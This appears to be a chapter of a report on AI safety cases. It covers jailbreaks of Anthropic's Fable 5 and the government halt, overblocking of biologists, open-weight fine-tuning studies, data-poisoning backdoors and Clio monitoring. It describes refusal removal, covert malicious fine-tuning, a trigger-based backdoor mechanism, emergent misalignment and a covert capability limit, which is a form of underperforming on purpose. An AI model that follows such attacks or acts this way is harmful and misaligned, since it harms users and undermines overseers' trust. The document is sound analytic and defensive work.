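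Whether AISI had found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic reserves the term for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. A jailbreak that works on single questions in several areas but fails on long tasks is broader than a jailbreak for one task, but not universal by this definition. Anthropic could truthfully report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but a reader who saw only that statement would have thought the safeguards were stronger than they were.

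The safeguards were still a large improvement. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could keep trying for up to 400 turns and start again after a block. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but Fable 5 completed only 5%.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers and that it covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

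Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. It later emerged that officials had learned of a report by the Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied the same day. It wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. It suspected that no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

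Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

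Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in describing the bypass as trivial. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that officials had worked with the company for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

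### What one bypass could refute

If the safety case's top claim had been that nobody could bypass the safeguards, Amazon's report would have refuted it, but AISI had already bypassed them before the launch, and Anthropic had published the result. A government that consistently required safeguards nobody could bypass would have had to stop Fable 5 on 9 June, along with competing models.

Anthropic claimed that the safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use. A bypass alone can't settle whether this is true, because that depends on how much the bypass adds to the expected damage, as in the calculation by Clymer and colleagues. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and existing models give attackers a 5% chance of success. The expected damage is then $50 million a year. If a bypass of Fable 5 reveals only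 flaws that the other models also find, the chance stays at 5% and the bypass adds nothing. If it gives attackers the full abilities of Mythos 5 and raises their chance to 20%, it adds $150 million a year.

Knowing only that someone got past the classifiers isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. Knowing that the flaws in the demonstration were easy to find isn't enough either, because the same technique might also work on hard ones. Anthropic's strongest statement is therefore that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but it has not published its tests in enough detail for outsiders to check this.

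The classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, so Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets answers to some of those requests, or at most to ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do something specific and dangerous, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic considers every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after launch, and that Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak.

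The label "minor" is debatable for the Amazon report. In July Anthropic published a list of uses the classifiers should block, with exploit development among the high-risk ones. Code that demonstrates an exploit seems to belong there, even if a weaker model could have written it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned this code. It may be fairer to say that Amazon found a narrow harmful jailbreak that gave attackers little they didn't already have. That would refute the claim that the classifiers block exploit development, but not the claim about overall risk.

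Along with the list, Anthropic published its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers no more capability than their existing tools gets CJS-0 without further scoring, although reviewers can raise a score if they think it understates the danger. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the jailbreak it describes would score CJS-0. Anthropic thus wrote its side of the argument into a proposed industry standard it is drafting with partners including Amazon.

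One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that a jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been a major gain for attackers. Today the same output would give them no gain, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe enough, because the existing tools include other companies' AI models. If attackers start with a 5% chance of success and ten releases in a row each add one percentage point, their chance rises to 15%. Every developer can truthfully report that it added very little, but a government has reason to care about the total.

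On 12 June the government could also reasonably have wanted to stop people using Fable 5 until someone had established how much the technique could bypass. A temporary halt is much easier to defend than a rule that one bypass disqualifies a model. But the developer needs to know what it must show to end the halt, and the letter Anthropic received gave no details.

### How long the repair took

Anthropic shut off access within hours of receiving the order, and Fable 5 was available again 19 days later. That is within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow for correcting a dangerous deployment. But the timing is weak evidence about Anthropic's own procedures, because the company thought the bypass too minor to justify withdrawing the model and did so because the law required it. The 19 days also include the time officials took to decide. Anthropic doesn't say when Amazon discovered the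 technique, so outsiders can't work out how long it had been available to anyone who found it.

It is also hard to tell from the new classifier's success rate of over 99% how safe the model is. If each attempt had a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. In practice, attempts with the same technique may fail for the same reason, and 100 blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

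Since then, Anthropic has invited researchers to submit possible jailbreaks and said it is creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. In the system card for the successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of its scale. This claim is more useful than "no jailbreaks" because testers can try to disprove it, but a trivial example would not be enough.

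### How long universal jailbreaks take to find

The most common measure of the strength of a model's safeguards is how long an expert needs to break them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* details the 40-fold increase that the UK government cites, which comes from comparing two models released six months apart and tested on biological misuse. Breaking the first model's safeguards took ten minutes because a publicly known technique still worked. The second model took more than seven hours and required the testers to develop a new jailbreak.

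In 2026, according to The Decoder, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

| Model | Misuse tested | Expert time | What the testers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (2024–2025) | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
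| Model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including agent tasks |
| Fable 5 (2026) | Cyber | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
| Fable 5 (2026) | Cyber | About 2 days more | Some steps of an attack, but no reliable complete one |

In its findings on Fable 5, as Anthropic quotes them, AISI warned that the time spent does not measure how strong the model's safeguards are compared with those of other models, because the testing period was short and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The table's increase from ten minutes to more than two days is therefore not good evidence of steady progress. The time also depends heavily on the kind of misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI, put it at five hours for biological misuse but only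 ten minutes for other harmful content.

Safeguards also don't automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). It attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the problem in the month before it launched Fable 5.

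Expert hours are also a poor guide to how long the safeguards would delay a novice. If an expert spends three days finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, anyone else can use it as soon as they've read the post.

Automation weakens the measure further. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying it on Fable 5's safeguards and made some progress, but found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI also automated its search for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years. Like Anthropic, it argues that its safeguards will prevent severe harm even if an attacker gets past one of them. As machines do more of the searching, computing cost may become a better measure than expert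 hours.

### The cost of blocking too much

Anthropic could reduce the risk further by blocking more requests, but this would hurt legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but nearly all the people affected may be legitimate users. If the share is 4% and one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, the classifiers interrupt 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 399 of those belong to legitimate users. Most of them lose little because they still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Those whose work is hard enough to need the better model lose the most.

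Biologists fared worst. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. People who asked what their lab results meant, or who were studying for a biology exam, could be switched to the weaker model. On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier that reduced these interruptions by about 85%. If the new classifier is as safe as the company believes, most of the earlier blocking did not make anyone safer.

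For programmers, by contrast, the classifier that Anthropic trained to satisfy the government flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to the company. The extra flags come from trying to block a technique that, by Anthropic's own account, gave attackers nothing new. The withdrawal left Fable 5's users without access for 19 days and interrupted organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved their access on 26 June, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners.

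Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and reversed the policy a day after launch when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The replacement policy openly passes the affected requests to an Opus model. A hidden limit may be harder for an attacker to work around, but honest users and outside testers can't tell whether a poor answer is due to the limit or to the model's lack of ability.

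A better classifier can't remove all of these drawbacks, because Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context applies here too. A vaccine researcher may need to grow the pathogen that a terrorist wants, and a security tester breaks into a client's network in much the same way as a thief. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authority. In August, Fable 5 was still passing questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

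## Fine-tuned copies of open-weight models

Anthropic could respond to the Fable 5 jailbreak by switching the model off, training a new classifier and switching it on again. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, because customers run their own copies of the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. If a customer retrains a copy to answer questions about hotel bookings, the result is a new model, called a derivative, that the original developer may never hear of.

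### What the developer can no longer rely on

Most of the safeguards around Fable 5 are separate from the model, and someone running their own copy of an open-weight model has no reason to install anything similar. The developer can't ban these users or spot suspicious patterns in their traffic, because they don't need an account and their traffic never reaches the developer. The developer also can't recall the model, because removing it from a website leaves downloaded copies intact.

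Developers train refusals into a model's weights, so copies inherit them, but further training can remove them. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to a congressional report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Attackers may not need to retrain the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

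Companies that host open-weight models can add their own filters, which helps their customers. But a safety case can't rely on those filters, because an attacker will choose a copy without them. The developer is left with an inability argument, which has to cover every version of the model that someone else could make.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI had to make such an argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often reported how many unsafe requests the model refused, but that result may no longer hold once someone modifies the model. OpenAI instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before release to try to make it as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes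 this method and calls it malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. This limit is reasonable because anyone who could train such a model wouldn't need OpenAI's.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was not close to High in that category and that a little more training was unlikely to bring it much closer.

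The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology tasks with access to a web browser, and another on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, competition puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. OpenAI published only an outline of the method and did not release the resulting weights.

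Wallace and colleagues compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what a jailbreaker might get from it. They also tested three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without retraining them.

### What the retrained models could do

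On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model usually did worse than o3 and as well as or better than the other open-weight models:

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
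| Long answers about the stages of a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The retrained model beat the human expert baseline on the long answers. It did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even though the team had created training data to improve that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

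Matching o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High threshold, and it may not have been. METR (2025), which reviewed the experiments, describes o3 as close to the threshold. The model had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so the judgment that it was below High depended a good deal on the fourth, which tested finding mistakes in protocols. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

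Training on the puzzles slightly raised the model's score on professional-level cyber challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. The team also ran the models in five simulated computer networks, where an attack needs a chain of steps. All of them, including o3, failed every time unless they received hints.

Wallace and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the small gain. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent. Repeated attempts could help an attacker more. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts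 when searching a copy of public code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a bank's live system would probably attract attention.

### The outside review and the decision to release

METR and other outside reviewers saw an early draft, a description of the training data, and results from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI asked only for test improvements that it could make within 14 business days. It didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

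METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. Six were urgent, and METR considered five of those implemented. Some of the recommendations changed the evidence. After METR asked for further checks on the protocol test, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version because the earlier one had made them look better than they were.

The sixth was to publish clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap in an inability argument, because readers can see that the retrained model scored about as well as o3 but not how far either model was from the limit. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and removed one reference to an unpublished draft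 at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions did not change.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High even after this retraining. Wallace and colleagues add that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available but would not significantly advance it, and OpenAI published the weights.

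### What the argument takes for granted

OpenAI's argument assumes that nobody else will get much more capability out of the model than OpenAI did. One good reason to believe this is that OpenAI used some of the best training methods in the world on a model it knew well, and few criminals could match that. But Wallace and colleagues list several limitations of their work. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't restore the material on biological and other weapons that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

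METR describes a more awkward hypothetical case, in which a biology start-up spends heavily on retraining gpt-oss to design laboratory experiments, then publishes its own weights so that other scientists can benefit. A malicious user could start from the start-up's model and have much less work left to do. OpenAI's threat model excluded this possibility, even though only the last user needs to have bad intentions. This is perhaps the study's most important omission regarding repurposing.

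The argument also relies on comparable open-weight models already being available. The team did not retrain the competing models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and, if anything, made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. As with Fable 5, the problem is that each release can add little risk beyond the last while the total keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

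Finally, a conclusion from August 2025 has to hold for as long as copies exist. Over that time, the claim about added risk can remain true even if the claim about capability does not. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success with the other open-weight models and 2.1% with gpt-oss, so the release adds 0.1 percentage points. A year later, better training methods raise the chance with gpt-oss to 4%, but newer open-weight models give the attacker 6%. The release now adds nothing, although gpt-oss has become nearly twice as dangerous. Open-weight models have in fact improved a great deal since August 2025. In 2025 no model in OpenAI's study could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. In October 2026 AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at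 least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. The two sets of tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little risk therefore probably still holds, partly because more dangerous models have since appeared. Its claim that no retrained version can reach High is harder to judge, because OpenAI never published the margin and training methods have improved. It would be useful for OpenAI to repeat its attack with today's methods. But if a retrained version reached High, the company could only correct the safety case and warn people, because the weights would still be available.

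### Harm from innocent fine-tuning

Most people who retrain a model want it to do a job better, but they can still damage its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues retrained two chat models on ordinary requests, such as summarising a text, paired with answers. After training on one popular dataset, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%. For Meta's Llama 2, the rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Both models are now old, but the experiment showed that a developer can't assume a model's refusals will survive a customer's training on harmless data.

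In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. The retrained model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. On a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave answers that were hostile to humans or otherwise misaligned about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

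The flawed code alone doesn't explain the change. When the researchers altered the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the misalignment disappeared, even though the assistant's answers stayed the same. One interpretation is that the model had learned what kind of assistant would secretly give a trusting user bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

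Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained small open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples. But the company that retrained the model has to notice the problem before it can fix it, and a firm that builds a coding assistant has little reason to test it on questions unrelated to coding.

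A safety case like OpenAI's for gpt-oss can survive fine-tuning because it never relied on the model's refusals. A broader claim, that the model treats its users decently, applies only to the version the developer tested. A bank that trains its copy on careless investment tips needs its own evidence that the copy still treats users decently.

### Poisoned data that looks harmless

The bank could try to protect itself by testing each set of training data before using it, but these tests could miss poisoned examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that such examples can have almost no effect alone, then create a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, once someone adds clean examples of the same kind.

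In their first experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for other users without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

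They explain this with a simple regression model, whose basic idea fits into two equations. Let "task" be how strongly the model associates German with number lists, "trigger" how strongly it associates German with the name Michael, and 1 mean that the example came from the German-speaking source. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so training on those examples determines only the sum:

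task + trigger = 1

The model tends to attribute the effect to the task, so nothing unusual happens when Michael asks for a short story. The clean examples contain the task without the name, and their source did not speak German:

task = 0

Together the equations give trigger = 1. The clean examples have taught the model to connect German with Michael.

The same mechanism worked with misbehaviour as well as with harmless German answers. The researchers used examples in which an assistant games the criteria for a task, paired with an instruction that openly asks for this. Developers sometimes add such instructions in the hope that the model will cheat only when told to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the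 rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant stayed about the same.

The experiments used small models. For the effect to occur, the poisoned examples need a trigger that the clean ones lack, and there have to be enough of them. Unrelated clean data doesn't create the backdoor. But a company that buys a data set, tests it alone and then mixes it with its own records could unknowingly meet these conditions. To be safe, it has to test the model trained on the final mixture, and even then it may not try the prompt that sets off the backdoor.

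### Fine-tuning through a provider's API

Companies can also retrain closed models by uploading examples to the developer and using the resulting model through the developer's API. Qi et al. and Betley et al. both retrained OpenAI models this way, so keeping the weights private didn't prevent either kind of harm. But the developer of a closed model has more ways to respond than the developer of an open-weight model. It can inspect the uploaded examples, test the new model before the customer gets it, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and switch the model off.

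Inspecting the examples is the weakest of these measures. Halawi, Wei and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) that a customer could train GPT-4 on examples that each looked innocent and get a model that followed harmful instructions 99% of the time. Their method also got past safety tests and filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Clarke and colleagues add that the same data can be harmless in one upload and harmful in another, so a provider would have to consider everything a customer has used to train a model.

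Tests of the finished model help more with honest customers, who aren't trying to hide anything, but the number of models is a problem. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 customer models and innocent training has seriously weakened the safeguards of 1% of them. If the provider's tests detect nine out of ten of those, they will miss ten. The provider can monitor how people use the models and withdraw one when a problem appears. A safety case that covers fine-tuning through an API should therefore specify which tests each new model must pass and which filters stay on afterwards. The developer can't simply assume that the original model's results still apply.

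### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

The developer of an open-weight model has to build any lasting protection into the weights. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is similar to the safety measures during development that Feakins and colleagues ask for.

OpenAI tried a mild form of data filtering with gpt-oss. It removed harmful content, particularly on biological hazards, and roughly halved the amount of training data from several biology sources. To see whether this reduction had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities and had received the full amount of data from those sources. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, so the reduction had apparently achieved little.

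O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got a better result with stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models kept their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and an agent that can search the web or a private library may find some of what the filter removed.

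The gpt-oss result is compatible with the one in *Deep Ignorance*. *Deep Ignorance* compared models that differed only in their training data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini also differed in other ways, and OpenAI had only reduced the amount of data from some biology sources. But the models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, and a larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

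A developer can also train a finished model to resist later changes. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported that their safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues tested this defence and another, and found that small changes in how they ran the attacks could make the protection fail. A developer who relied on the original tests would have overestimated how well the safeguards resisted tampering.

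Filtering is the more convincing defence at present, but it suits some dangers better than others. A general-purpose assistant can do without detailed knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus, but it needs to know programming, and understanding a software flaw well enough to repair it is much of what it takes to exploit it. For cyberattacks, the inability argument therefore depends mostly on how good open-weight models are in general.

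### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are now good enough to cast doubt on that argument. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far they lag behind closed models, using an index of general ability from the company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model's score, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same level. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

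The gap in cyber capability appears to be somewhat longer. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. All these figures depend on the tests used and on when companies release their models. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that.

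The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long a safeguards argument for a closed model remains useful. Fable 5's classifiers can keep attackers from using Fable 5, but Ergo matched Fable 5's general score less than six months after Fable 5 launched, and anyone can run Ergo without classifiers. That score doesn't prove that Ergo is as good at hacking as Fable 5, so GLM-5.3 is a clearer example. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete software exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced its first model with that ability. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

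Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying a competitor without safeguards as dangerous, but Epoch AI's result supports the same conclusion. A delay of months is still useful because it gives software companies time to repair flaws. A safety case should claim only a delay and specify its length.

### Derivatives in everyday products

On 20 November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had examined three companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.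 DoorDash, the food delivery company, had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families.

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the preceding year at the leading site for open-weight models. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one person may download the same file many times and another may serve millions of customers from a single copy. The chairmen also want the US to build open-weight models that compete with China's, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers of the Chinese ones. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

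The chairmen's point about tracing applies to open-weight models from any country. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the House report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. A programmer who had read a safety analysis of Moonshot's model would not have known that the analysis was relevant to Cursor, or which findings still held after Anysphere's training.

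The committees recommend a standard for recording where a model came from, and also an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. A customer could use this list to find out which original model to check for known faults, but would still need to know what each company along the way had changed and tested. Licences may forbid some changes, and the law may make whoever retrains a model responsible for it, but neither gives the customer the missing test results.

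Even a company that learns of a fault may need time to act. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, far longer than the month Clymer and colleagues allow. Even if a developer published a corrected version of its open-weight model the same day it discovered a serious fault, some customers could still be running the old version six months later.

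## Monitoring use: Anthropic's Clio and provider threat reports

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what users ask the model. This gives the developer a chance to notice uses that its safety case didn't assess, and to revise the case before serious harm occurs. Once a company has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't see how anyone uses that copy.

Monitoring is used both to catch misuse that the developer has already described, such as requests for malware, and to discover uses that nobody listed. Only discovery helps with unanticipated use, because a classifier trained to recognise malware requests won't detect that thousands of people have started asking about their divorces.

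Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, is the best-documented tool for discovering unanticipated uses. Public evidence of known misuse comes mainly from threat reports, in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe operations they have shut down.

### How Clio works

Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations". It sorts conversations by what people wanted, without a fixed list of categories. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process that comes down to five steps:

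1. **Extracting facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code counts some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a language model answers a question, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the similar ones, often into thousands of clusters.
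3. **Summarising.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. **Removing private detail.** Clio drops clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations. A model then checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could identify a person or a small group.
5. **Building a hierarchy.** Clio arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down.

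For example, one person in a public set of chats asked for a caption for a video about marketing small businesses. Clio put the request in a cluster about social media captions, within a broader group about digital marketing.

The main run covered a random sample of one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude in one week of October 2024. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, with over 10% of conversations. The thousands of small clusters included requests for Claude to interpret dreams or run a fantasy role-playing game. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a company with 100 million conversations a day could sort all of them for about $49,000 a day at 2024 prices.

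Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations about 20 known topics, spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, which matter most for safety. The researchers attribute part of the drop to overlapping topics and to Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful conversations for the test.

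To test privacy, an automated checker looked for identifying information in 5,000 real conversations. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, in about 1.5% of the summaries, and in none of the final cluster descriptions.

### What Clio found that other tools had missed

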